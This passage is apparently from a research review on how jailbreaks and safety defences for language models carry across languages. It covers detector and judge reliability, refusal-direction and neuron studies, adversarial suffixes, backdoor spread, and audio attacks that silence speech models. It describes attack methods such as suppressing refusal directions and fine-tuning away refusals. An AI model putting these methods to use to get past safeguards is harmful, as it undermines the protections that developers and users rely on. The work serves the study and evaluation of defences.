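Here f(x) is the prompt's vector, and s(x) is its similarity to the closest entry. The detector blocks the prompt if s(x) reaches a threshold. Alanova and colleagues tested it on English prompts and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of harmful prompts caught when the detector blocks at most about 1 per cent of harmless ones.

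| Benchmark | Caught in English | Caught in translation, average | Cut in successful jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injections from the codebook's own source | 25.6 | 21.7 | 96.2 |
| 2. Prompt injections from another source | 91.9 | 82.8 | 50.0 |
| 3. JailbreakBench | 23.0 | 18.0 | 43.7 |
| 4. Aegis 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 18.6 |

On the second benchmark, the detector kept about nine-tenths of its English detection rate after translation. On Aegis, which covers a wider variety of unsafe content, it failed in every language, including English. The type of request therefore mattered much more than the language. The difference between English and the translations was also smallest on Aegis, so an evaluator who looked only at that difference would wrongly conclude that the detector worked best there.

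The 96.2 per cent cut on the first benchmark looks inconsistent with a detection rate of about 22 per cent, so it must have been measured at a much lower threshold. In one Russian test, only about 8 of 500 harmful prompts got past the filter, whereas nearly four-fifths would have done so at the higher threshold. A low threshold also blocks more harmless prompts. Elsewhere in the paper, the full codebook wrongly blocked 80 per cent of the harmless English prompts on this benchmark and 29 to 55 per cent of the translated ones.

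Training the chatbot itself only in English also seems to leave it vulnerable in other languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained models to prefer refusals, using data in 12 European languages. English-only training was not enough to make the models safe in the other languages, even for the kinds of harm it covered. Multilingual training improved safety without lowering general performance.

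Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B trained by that project. Harmful requests in nine languages, of which only Italian is European, succeeded 0.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 3.3 per cent for the original model. A model that refused everything would score the same, so the apparent wide transfer needs to be checked with a matching test on harmless requests.

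### Do defences cross languages as readily as attacks?

Using more languages can strengthen both attacks and defences. When Liu and colleagues built their speech attack on Seamless in English, it succeeded in 37 per cent of unseen cases, compared with 90 per cent when they used four languages. MLJailDe was almost useless outside English when trained only on English data, but after multilingual training it caught an average of 95 per cent of jailbreaks in a language left out of that training. The two results are not comparable, because the first measures control over a translation and the second measures how well prompts are labelled.

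Attackers and defenders can both use fine-tuning to change a model's tendency to refuse, so it allows a closer comparison. Poppi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2 on 100 harmful English examples made it almost as unsafe in Italian and Chinese as in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that safety training in English alone was insufficient. Removing refusals may carry over to other languages more easily than adding them, perhaps because safety training also has to teach the model to recognise harmful requests in languages it knows less well. But the two studies used different data and tests, so the contrast is only suggestive.

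Other work suggests that the choice of training languages matters. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training in high-resource languages alone left Gemma 2 9B with an attack success rate of 1.16 per cent on a multilingual test. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines directions in a model's internal activity that control refusal. Directions taken from languages with at least partial safety training transferred widely to other languages, but those taken from languages where the model was strongly misaligned did not reliably control refusal in any language. A developer may therefore gain more from building strong safeguards in a few languages than weak ones in many.

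The defence studies also used fairly weak attacks. Dunca and colleagues tested direct requests, as did Neuwinger and colleagues when they compared trained and held-out languages. In a separate test with jailbreak wrappers, the training used by Neuwinger and colleagues cut the attack success rate on Apertus from 31.8 to 0.2 per cent. But those rates are averages across all the languages, and the training data already contained wrapped prompts. None of these studies tested an attacker who optimised against the finished defence in a language not used in that defence.

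Average success rates also understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the language. After training, 9.7 per cent of translated requests still succeeded against Apertus in Zulu, its weakest language, compared with an average of 2.3 per cent across held-out languages. A study of a defence should report the result for the worst language as well as the mean.

A direct comparison would build attacks and defences for the same model from the same pool of languages, and rotate the languages so that each one is sometimes seen and sometimes unseen by either side. The results could go into one model:

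log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂D + t

Here p is the probability that an attack succeeds. A is 1 if the attacker used the test language and 0 otherwise, D is the same for the defender, and t adjusts for the language's baseline vulnerability. A large positive β₁ would mean that attacks are much less effective in unseen languages, and a large negative β₂ would mean the same for defences. If β₂ were further from zero than β₁, defences would transfer between languages less well than attacks.

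## Judging attack success in many languages

Every success rate depends on a human or automatic judge to decide which outputs count as successes. If the judge makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, those mistakes affect the seen–unseen gap.

### How a judge can create or hide a gap

Suppose an attack succeeds half the time in both seen and unseen languages. The judge never mistakes a failure for a success, but it detects more of the successes in seen languages than in unseen ones.

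| | True success rate (%) | Successes detected (%) | Measured success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen languages | 50 | 95 | 47.5 |
| Unseen languages | 50 | 70 | 35.0 |
| Gap (percentage points) | 0 | | 12.5 |

The whole 12.5-point gap comes from the judge. Errors in the other direction can hide a real gap. If the true success rates were 50 per cent in seen languages and 30 per cent in unseen ones, and the judge made no errors in seen languages but counted two in seven failures as successes in unseen ones, both measured rates would be 50 per cent.

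A judge with the same error rates in every language can greatly shrink a real gap in attack success between languages. The judges behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, missed 16.4 per cent of hazardous answers and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. With those error rates in every language, true success rates of 60 and 10 per cent would be measured as about 65 and 42 per cent, shrinking the gap from 50 points to 23. As *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out, a judge can be equally accurate in two groups and still bias the comparison, because false alarms add more to the measured success rate where more attacks fail.

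An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the earlier formula for the measured rate to recover the true one:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the hypothetical, dividing each measured success rate by the share of successes the judge detects gives 50 per cent in both cases (47.5 / 0.95 and 35 / 0.70). But the judge's error rates have to come from human labels in each language, and small samples leave them very uncertain. If native speakers confirmed 50 successes in the unseen languages and the judge had detected 35 of them, the corrected rate could be between about 42 and 61 per cent.

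*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated a more general correction, which estimates the judge's average error from a sample labelled by people. Across 5,420 settings, tests using the correction found a difference where none existed 4.7 per cent of the time on average, close to the intended 5 per cent.

### How far native speakers agree

Native speakers are the usual standard for checking a judge, but they also disagree with one another. The ten-language comparison of two jailbreak methods described earlier comes from Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They sampled 100 answers per language for native speakers to label, and reported agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

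alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish, 0.76 in Chinese, 0.72 in German, Korean and Telugu, 0.71 in Arabic and Turkish, and 0.70 in Bengali. If half the answers were unsafe, two annotators labelling at random would disagree on 50 per cent of all answers. With these values of alpha, annotators would then have disagreed on 7 per cent of answers in English and 15 per cent in Bengali.

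Atil and colleagues were still looking for a Swahili-speaking annotator. This gap matters because both jailbreaks succeeded most often in Swahili against Claude Sonnet 4 on HarmBench. The samples also cover six models, two collections of requests and three kinds of prompt, so each language has only about three answers per combination. That is too few to show whether labels are less reliable for a particular model under attack. Agreement between annotators also does not show how often GPT-4o, which supplied the published labels, was right.

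### Similarity and entailment scores

Automatic scores that compare an output with a target sentence are cheap, but different scores can rank languages differently. Liu and colleagues reported average scores alongside the success counts from their paraphrase thresholds. These are the results for the English-only attack in unseen languages, at the loudest noise limit:

| Output language | Successes out of 60 | Average embedding similarity | Average entailment |
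|---|---|---|---|
| French | 32 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| German | 27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 22 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Mandarin | 20 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Italian | 17 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Mandarin has the highest average on both scores but the second-lowest number of successes. The attack may have produced many near misses in Mandarin, or the scoring models may generally give Mandarin sentences higher scores. Scoring unrelated sentences in each language would help tell which.

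Similarity is less reliable for judging jailbreaks, because refusals often repeat words from the request. Atil and colleagues found that safe and unsafe answers became more alike in embedding space under the logic jailbreak. They also trained small classifiers on embeddings of answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The best reached an F1 of 0.89 on that model's answers to plain requests, but only 0.68 on other models' answers, where its precision was 0.55 and nearly half of the answers it flagged as unsafe were safe. Adding an entailment score between request and answer significantly improved results for only one of the three embedding models they tried. The languages with the best and worst results differed between versions of the classifier, so no single language correction would work for all of them.

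### Model judges that read the original language

Atil and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each answer in its original language, because this was more accurate in their preliminary tests than translating into English first. Vij and colleagues compared a judge of this kind with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. Disagreement was at most 5 per cent in Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili. The amount of text available in a language evidently does not predict the judge's errors very well, although some languages had only part of the test.

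The disagreement was most often over an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge accepted many such answers and so missed successful attacks. This error can distort a comparison even if the judge treats each answer the same way in every language. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows why in a study of AI agents: if more of the successes in one group are hard to recognise, the judge will detect a smaller share of that group's successes.

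Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026) machine-translated the same English answers into five languages and gave them to six model judges, to separate the effect of an answer's language from that of its content. The table shows how much the judges agreed with one another on 56 answers to requests involving violence and similar harms.

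| Language | Is it safe? Alpha | Is it safe? Raw agreement (%) | Is it a refusal? Alpha | Is it a refusal? Raw agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 92.0 | 0.90 | 95.5 |
| French | 0.61 | 90.0 | 0.90 | 95.2 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 91.2 | 0.89 | 94.7 |
| Farsi | 0.56 | 90.7 | 0.89 | 95.1 |
| Hindi | 0.48 | 89.5 | 0.93 | 96.6 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 90.3 | 0.92 | 96.2 |

On safety, alpha falls from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, while raw agreement hardly changes. Raw agreement is misleading here because most answers were harmless, so judges who labelled nearly everything safe would agree most of the time. The judges recognised refusals about equally well in every language, so a scoring method based on refusals may look very reliable even if it measures harm poorly.

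Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right, because a panel of models may share the same mistakes. On a sample of jailbreak results from five of the countries in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 with each other (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement). GPT-5.2 had a kappa of only 0.65 with human labels, and Gemini agreed with the human labels on 80.3 per cent of answers.

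Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges on general tasks instead of safety. They gave five models that are now old correct answers in 25 languages and asked whether each answer was right. Kappa across languages averaged about 0.3, and consistency was worst in low-resource languages. These kappa values make the judges look less consistent than they were. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 per cent of the answers to reading questions, yet its kappa was 0.14 because the few answers it rejected differed between languages. A majority vote of three open models was more consistent than the best of the three on only two of the five tasks.

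Newer judges agree more closely with human safety labels. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83 between GPT-5.2 and human labels on 300 answers in ten languages. The average kappa for English alone was 0.96, which suggests that more of the disagreement is in other languages. Native speakers labelled the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, but in the remaining languages the annotators relied on Google Translate and could have missed anything the translation lost. *IndicSafe* (2026) used bilingual annotators to check GPT-4o in 12 South Asian languages and found a kappa of about 0.64.

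These overall figures can hide very unreliable judging in one language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, found studies that gave no reliability figure for individual languages. One Arabic evaluation relied on GPT-4's 85 per cent agreement with people on an English benchmark.

*MrGuard* (2025) measures a safety classifier's consistency as the share of parallel prompts that get the same label in English and another language. A classifier that labelled every prompt safe would score 100 per cent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting missed harm and false alarms separately.

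### Back-translation into English

Instead of using a multilingual judge, researchers can translate answers into English and use a judge that works well in English. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) did this in *Minionese*, running a benchmark of 385 harmful requests in 18 languages on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They passed the translated answers to WildGuard, a safety classifier that is less reliable outside English, and counted an attack as successful whenever WildGuard did not label the answer a refusal.

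Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation gets worse in the lowest-resource languages and may bias their results there. Under their rule, the bias would probably inflate success, because a garbled refusal may no longer look like one. Indirect refusals could also inflate success, since any that WildGuard fails to recognise count as successful attacks. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would seem impolite, and that in Farsi and Cantonese they sometimes just offered a lawful alternative.

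WildGuard's labels matched human judgements on every answer in a random spot check, but Ifebi and colleagues do not give the sample size. If they checked 30 answers, a perfect match would still be compatible with an error rate of about 10 per cent.

The two studies can be roughly compared because both gave Qwen2.5 7B harmful requests from AdvBench in Swahili, without a jailbreak. Ifebi and colleagues measured a success rate of 96 per cent, and Atil and colleagues 36 per cent. Scoring could explain a lot of this 60-point difference, because Ifebi and colleagues count a fluent answer on the wrong subject as a success, while Atil and colleagues count it as invalid. It may not explain all of it, because the studies also used different translations and selections of requests.

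Another result suggests a fault somewhere in the *Minionese* pipeline. Translated requests in Scottish Gaelic succeeded 90 per cent of the time on Qwen, but converting them to the Latin alphabet reduced this to zero. Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should have changed very little.

### Why two labels are not enough

An answer to a harmful request may comply with it, refuse it, or be irrelevant or incoherent. A judge with only two labels must give one of them to the third kind of answer. A model that misunderstands the request therefore looks safe if every answer that is not harmful counts as safe (safety-by-failure), but dangerous if every answer that is not a refusal counts as a successful attack.

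Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, had GPT-4o sort answers from a version of Llama 3 8B into safe, unsafe and invalid, using about 315 harmful requests per language. In English, it found 305 safe answers, 9 unsafe and none invalid. In Swahili, it found 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The attack success rate in Swahili depends heavily on how the evaluator treats the invalid answers:

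| Treatment of invalid answers | English (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failed attacks | 2.9 | 41.5 |
| Leave out | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Count as successful attacks | 2.9 | 71.7 |

The difference between the two languages therefore ranges from 39 to 69 points for the same answers. Even within one study, Atil and colleagues treated invalid answers in two ways, leaving them out of their unsafe rates but counting them as unsafe when training their classifiers.

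The third label is also difficult to apply. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 71 of the same Swahili answers invalid and 111 safe, while the other judge labelled 94 invalid and 88 safe. The two judges labelled similar numbers unsafe, 133 and 129, though these may not have been the same answers.

Answers can pass automatic filters for incoherent text without addressing the request. The filter in *Minionese* checks that an answer is in the right language or English, uses valid characters and has at least 20 of them, but not that it is relevant. Nearly every answer passed, and Ifebi and colleagues took this as confirmation that the successes were genuine safety failures. When Vij and colleagues asked in Telugu about the parentage of someone connected to a man in Yokohama, one model ended up discussing the actress Reese Witherspoon. They added a "not applicable" label during their project for such answers.

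The extra label makes less difference for models that understand the language well. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that several Grok models gave more unsafe answers in English than in low-resource languages, and checked whether poor comprehension was the reason. Only 2.2 per cent of the answers showed incomprehension, and correcting for it changed the success rates by less than one point.

### Errors in the test prompts

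Faulty test prompts would make the results misleading even if the judge were perfect. Zhang, Patel and colleagues asked native speakers to check 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts from MultiJail, a widely used collection supposedly translated by native speakers. They found noticeable problems in 11 per cent of the prompts, including 40 with poor or unintelligible translations.

To measure the effect, they fitted a model borrowed from educational testing, which separates a student's ability from the difficulty of each question. Lightly rewritten, it is:

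P(safe answer) = σ( a × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here σ turns the result into a probability. θ is the chatbot's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones. τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, which should be high where a bad translation has made unsafe answers more likely.

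Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ. But the 50 most extreme cases included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, "hot-wire a car" was translated as "warm a car". A high τ means an unusually large number of unsafe labels, so the judge may have counted harmless answers to a harmless question as successful attacks. A few errors like this hardly affect an average over hundreds of prompts, but they could seriously distort an experiment with only five target sentences, such as the speech translation attack.

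Accurately translated prompts can also fail as tests. Of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, 12 involved a concept or framing that did not carry over to the other culture, such as a reference to the FBI. The Canadian team working with Vij and colleagues found that a Cantonese prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright in Canada expired in 2016. Native speakers who review prompts should therefore check both that the translation is correct and that the request would still be harmful where the model's users live.

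## Why some attacks cross languages and others do not

The usual explanation for why an attack works in unseen languages has three steps. First, a multilingual model represents similar meanings in similar ways across languages. Second, an attack can act on that shared representation. Third, the attack should therefore work in any language the model represents this way, including languages the attacker never tried. The "semantic centre" that Liu and colleagues propose for speech translation is one version of this argument. The third step is the weakest. Studies of models' internal activity support the first two fairly well, though more in some models than in others.

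### Features shared between languages

Researchers test the first step by breaking a model's internal activity into features, patterns that each respond to something fairly specific, and checking which features are active when the same content appears in different languages. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for English, French and Chinese.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages to find out where in the network this sharing happens. They measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages:

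H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l

Here p_l is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. H is zero for a feature active in only one language, and highest for one equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, H was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern was the same whether English made up 90 or 20 per cent of the training data. It also appeared in a model trained without English, so the shared representation in the middle layers can't simply be English. In Llama 3.2 1B, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also found that features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers.

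Models vary widely in how many features they share across languages. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five small models solve the same mathematics problems in six languages, then counted how many of the 128 features active in one language were also active in another.

| Model | Features shared between two languages (%) |
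|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 11–15, rising to 50–62 in later layers |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6 |

The analysis included only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, so Llama solved them in both English and Chinese using hardly any of the same features. This is evidence against the first step, at least for Llama, but it is not conclusive because the tool that extracts the features may split one concept into several language-specific ones.

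Bogdanov and Huang also checked whether shared features have the same function in different languages. They replaced the features' values in one language with the values from another, and measured how much the model's next prediction changed. The prediction usually changed less when the values came from the same problem than when they came from a different one, which supports the first step. But making the languages look more similar did not always make their features more interchangeable. A second version of the extraction tool, trained to represent each problem alike in every language, made the languages look more similar at nearly every layer, but it made the features more interchangeable at all 25 Qwen layers tested, only 7 of Llama's 17 and none of Gemma's 16.

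Gemma's high sharing across languages may help explain why backdoors spread between languages more readily in Gemma than in Llama, although the backdoor studies used other versions of both models.

### The refusal direction

The representation that controls refusal matters most for a jailbreak. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this representation in 14 languages. They calculated a refusal direction for each language by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The directions were roughly parallel across languages.

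They also found that suppressing the English direction made models comply with many more harmful requests in every language. Directions measured in German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and compliance generally approached or exceeded 90 per cent. Strengthening the English direction had the opposite effect. On Gemma 2 9B, it reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba.

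These experiments changed the model's activity directly, which an attacker who can only send prompts cannot do. They show that the languages share a target, but not that a prompt built in one language will reach it in another.

Parallel directions also do not make a model equally safe in every language. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B without any intervention. A higher separation score means that the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests falls into two more distinct groups.

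| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests obeyed (%) | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 82.9 |
| Separation score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues attribute jailbreaks in languages other than English to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests. This fits the difference between English and the other languages, but not the one between Yoruba and German. Llama complied with about 24 times as many harmful requests in Yoruba as in German, even though its separation score was higher in Yoruba. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score without making them distinct from the harmless ones.

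*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. Without any intervention, the model obeyed 24.7 per cent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik. Such high baselines can make a useless direction look powerful. After the researcher suppressed the Tajik direction, Qwen obeyed 92.0 per cent of Tajik requests, exactly as many as before. The paper therefore measures how much of the remaining room for change an intervention used up:

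Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the share of harmful requests obeyed. For Tajik, Δ was 0 with the Tajik direction and about 0.89 with the English one. Strengthening the English direction also cut compliance in Tajik from 92 to 43 per cent. Qwen can evidently refuse in Tajik, but it seldom refuses harmful Tajik requests. The Tajik direction probably failed because Qwen hardly ever refused in Tajik, so there was little refusal to measure. An attack built in Tajik might also transfer badly, because the attacker would have had few refusals to overcome.

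Studies of individual neurons find that languages only partly share the neurons involved in refusal. In Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, identified neurons that help produce refusals both in English and in another language, making up less than 0.3 per cent of the total. Disabling them in Qwen raised the success rate of harmful requests outside English from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent, while disabling random neurons raised it only to 18.4. Languages that shared more of these neurons with English also tended to be safer. But disabling all the safety neurons found for each language had a much larger effect, raising the average success rate across all the languages, including English, from 15.6 to 41.5 per cent. Refusal outside English therefore seems to depend on language-specific neurons too. *Safety Kernel* (2026) identified safety neurons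 separately in each language, without using English as the reference, and also found a common subset that affects safety.

Refusal may also be hard to separate from the language of the conversation. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) compared the features most closely linked to safety with those that identify the language. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two sets affected the model's activity in similar directions, especially in the late layers, but in Gemma 2 9B they were largely separate. Where they overlap, suppressing safety features can also change the language of the answer. An attack on refusal might therefore have more language-specific effects in Llama than in Gemma, although this analysis used only the top five features of each kind.

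### Requests that do not trigger refusal

A shared refusal mechanism protects a language only if harmful requests in that language activate it. In the mechanistic part of *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues treat refusal as a threshold:

r · h > τ

Here r is the refusal direction measured in English, h is the model's activations on the request, and τ is the threshold at which the model refuses. A request can stay below τ because the activations do not encode the harm, or because they encode it in a form that adds little along r.

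To distinguish these cases, Ifebi and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The probes generally scored at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, in well-resourced languages and in a middle group that included Turkish and Hindi. Yet the models often complied with harmful requests in the middle group. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes scored close to 0.5 in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models represent harm in the middle group without refusing, and that this representation breaks down in the languages with the least data.

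The probes' high scores may overstate how well the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one that differed in a few words, such as a letter encouraging peace instead of one inciting violence. A probe could score well by detecting the words for violence, whether or not the model represented the request as harmful. The probes already scored highly in the early layers, which fits this simpler explanation.

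The directions that separated harmful from harmless requests also differed between languages. They were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones in well-resourced languages and 85 to 90 degrees in the least-resourced. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so 40 to 65 degrees is a substantial overlap. But each probe had thousands of weights and was trained on at most 770 prompts, so two probes trained on different halves of the English data might also differ by a large angle. Measuring that angle would provide a useful baseline.

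Ifebi and colleagues then looked for several directions that each separate harmful from harmless requests in English. Only the main one also worked well in other languages. On Qwen, its margin between the two kinds of request was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in other languages. On Llama, the corresponding figures were 2.8 and 0.75. The other four directions had margins near or below zero outside English. This suggests that an English jailbreak could transfer if it moves the model along the main direction, but might fail in other languages if it exploits one of the others. Ifebi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they did not alter the models' activity to see whether behaviour changed.

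### What predicts transfer between prompts

Stronger evidence that prompts can act on the refusal direction comes from experiments in English. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied suffixes, which are short strings of apparent nonsense that an attacker adds to a harmful request. For each of four models, they optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it was not optimised for.

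They compared two possible predictors of success on a new request. One was the similarity in meaning between the new request and the original. The other was how far the suffix moved the model away from refusal, which they call the push:

push = a · v − a′ · v

Here v is the refusal direction, a is the model's activity on the request alone, and a′ is its activity with the suffix added. The table shows how much an increase of one standard deviation in each predictor, analysed separately, multiplied the odds of success. The last column gives the share of the variation in success that similarity explained.

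| Model | Push | Similarity of meaning | Variation explained by similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | × 13 | × 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Vicuna 13B | × 18 | × 1.1 | under 0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | × 35 | × 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | × 3.6 | × 1.3 | 0.8 |

Push predicts success much better than similarity does, but the comparison is biased towards it. Ball and colleagues measured push on the same request and suffix whose success they were predicting, so it partly reflects a model that is already about to comply, whereas similarity depends only on the two requests. A small experiment gives some evidence that push also helps cause success. When they rewarded push while optimising suffixes for Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent at the best setting, though stronger rewards reduced it.

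Ball and colleagues did not test attacks across languages, but their results suggest that a suffix built in English would work in Bengali if it still pushed the model away from refusal, and that a faithful translation of the request would not guarantee that push. However, the weak effect of similarity in meaning may not extend to translations, because the study compared 100 different harmful requests, and a request is usually closer in meaning to its translation than any two of those are to each other. Measuring how strongly the same suffixes push the model away from refusal on translated requests would settle this.

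### An attack that depends on the language spoken

Shared representations do not make transfer between languages inevitable. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) built an attack that works in one well-supported language but not in another. It targets Qwen2-Audio 7B, a model that follows written instructions about recorded speech. The attack is a fixed 3.2-second sound, placed before a recording, that stops the model from producing any output.

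They first optimised a general version of the sound on English speech. When the model was transcribing, this sound made it output nothing for 100 per cent of English recordings in a multilingual test set, 98.4 per cent of Chinese, 93.7 per cent of Japanese, 92.0 per cent of French and 74.0 per cent of German. Transfer was weakest to German, although German is closely related to English. Like the images that lengthen a model's answers, the sound acts on the token that ends the output, so its transfer may not depend on shared meaning between languages.

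The selective versions were meant to silence one spoken language and leave the transcription of another unchanged. The last two columns give the error rate in the spared language.

| Silenced language | Spared language | Silenced as intended (%) | Silenced by mistake (%) | Errors without attack (%) | Errors with attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 85.4 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
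| French | English | 62.1 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 19.0 |
| English | Chinese | 85.4 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Chinese | English | 92.6 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 14.9 |

Ma and colleagues optimised the sound to attack English and spare French, so French was not an unseen language. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can prevent transfer, but not that an attack will fail to transfer when the attacker ignores the other languages. A test in German would show how the sound affects a language that neither goal covers.

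A simplified formula shows how the same model can allow both results. Suppose that an attack δ has an effect in language l made up of a shared part and a part specific to that language:

e_l(δ) = s(δ) + g_l(δ)

An attacker who uses only English can raise either s or g_English, and the attack transfers to the extent that it relies on s. Adding attack languages favours s, which helps in all of them at once. An attacker who wants to affect English and spare French needs a large difference between the two effects:

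e_English − e_French = g_English − g_French

The shared part cancels out. Shared representations therefore permit transfer without forcing it, and the result depends on what the attacker optimises.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

Success in an unseen language can also have causes that do not involve shared meaning. Each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Seen languages | Unseen languages |
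|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning | High success | Success even in unrelated languages with other scripts, increasing as the attacker adds varied languages |
| Shared words and scripts | High success | Success mainly in languages that share vocabulary or a script with an attack language |
| Damage before language is processed | High success for untargeted attacks | Similar success with any attack language, but almost none for a specific target message |
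| Weaker safety training | Lower success if the attack language has strong safeguards | High success even without an attack, so the attack adds little |
| Weaker comprehension | High success if the model knows the language well | Low success, many irrelevant answers, and poor results on harmless tasks and native attacks |

Shared words and scripts cannot explain some of the clearest cases of transfer. Adding Mandarin to the speech translation attack greatly improved its results in Italian, and backdoors planted in Spanish and Indonesian worked in Chinese but not in German. Script can still affect safety. Ifebi and colleagues found that harmful Korean requests to Aya succeeded 14 per cent of the time in ordinary Korean script and 98 per cent of the time in Latin letters. If sharing a script with English extended English safeguards to Korean, Latin letters should have made the model safer.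 The unfamiliar spelling is a likelier cause, but the same scoring method gave an implausible result for Scottish Gaelic, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Hindi and Urdu would be a good test of the role of script, since their everyday spoken forms are very similar but their scripts differ.

Damage to the input is a serious rival explanation for why untargeted image attacks cross languages, because the encoder produces the same corrupted features whatever the language of the prompt. It explains much less about speech attacks. Liu and colleagues' translation attack made the model produce a chosen message, and it transferred better as they added attack languages. Ma and colleagues put their adversarial sound before the speech, leaving the recording intact, and the model could still transcribe the languages that the selective versions of the attack did not target.

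Weaker safety training can explain a great deal about jailbreaks, but it cannot explain attacks that cause wrong captions or translations, because those attacks have no safeguards to overcome. It can explain negative seen–unseen gaps for jailbreaks built in English, such as the adversarial prompt that worked better on GPT-4o in most other languages.

Attacks succeed less often when a model understands a language poorly and more often when it has not learned to refuse in that language, and both effects can occur in the same model. Success would then be low in English, where the model understands and refuses, higher in languages it understands but has not learned to refuse in, and low again in languages it barely understands. Comparing English with only one other language could therefore show a gap in either direction.

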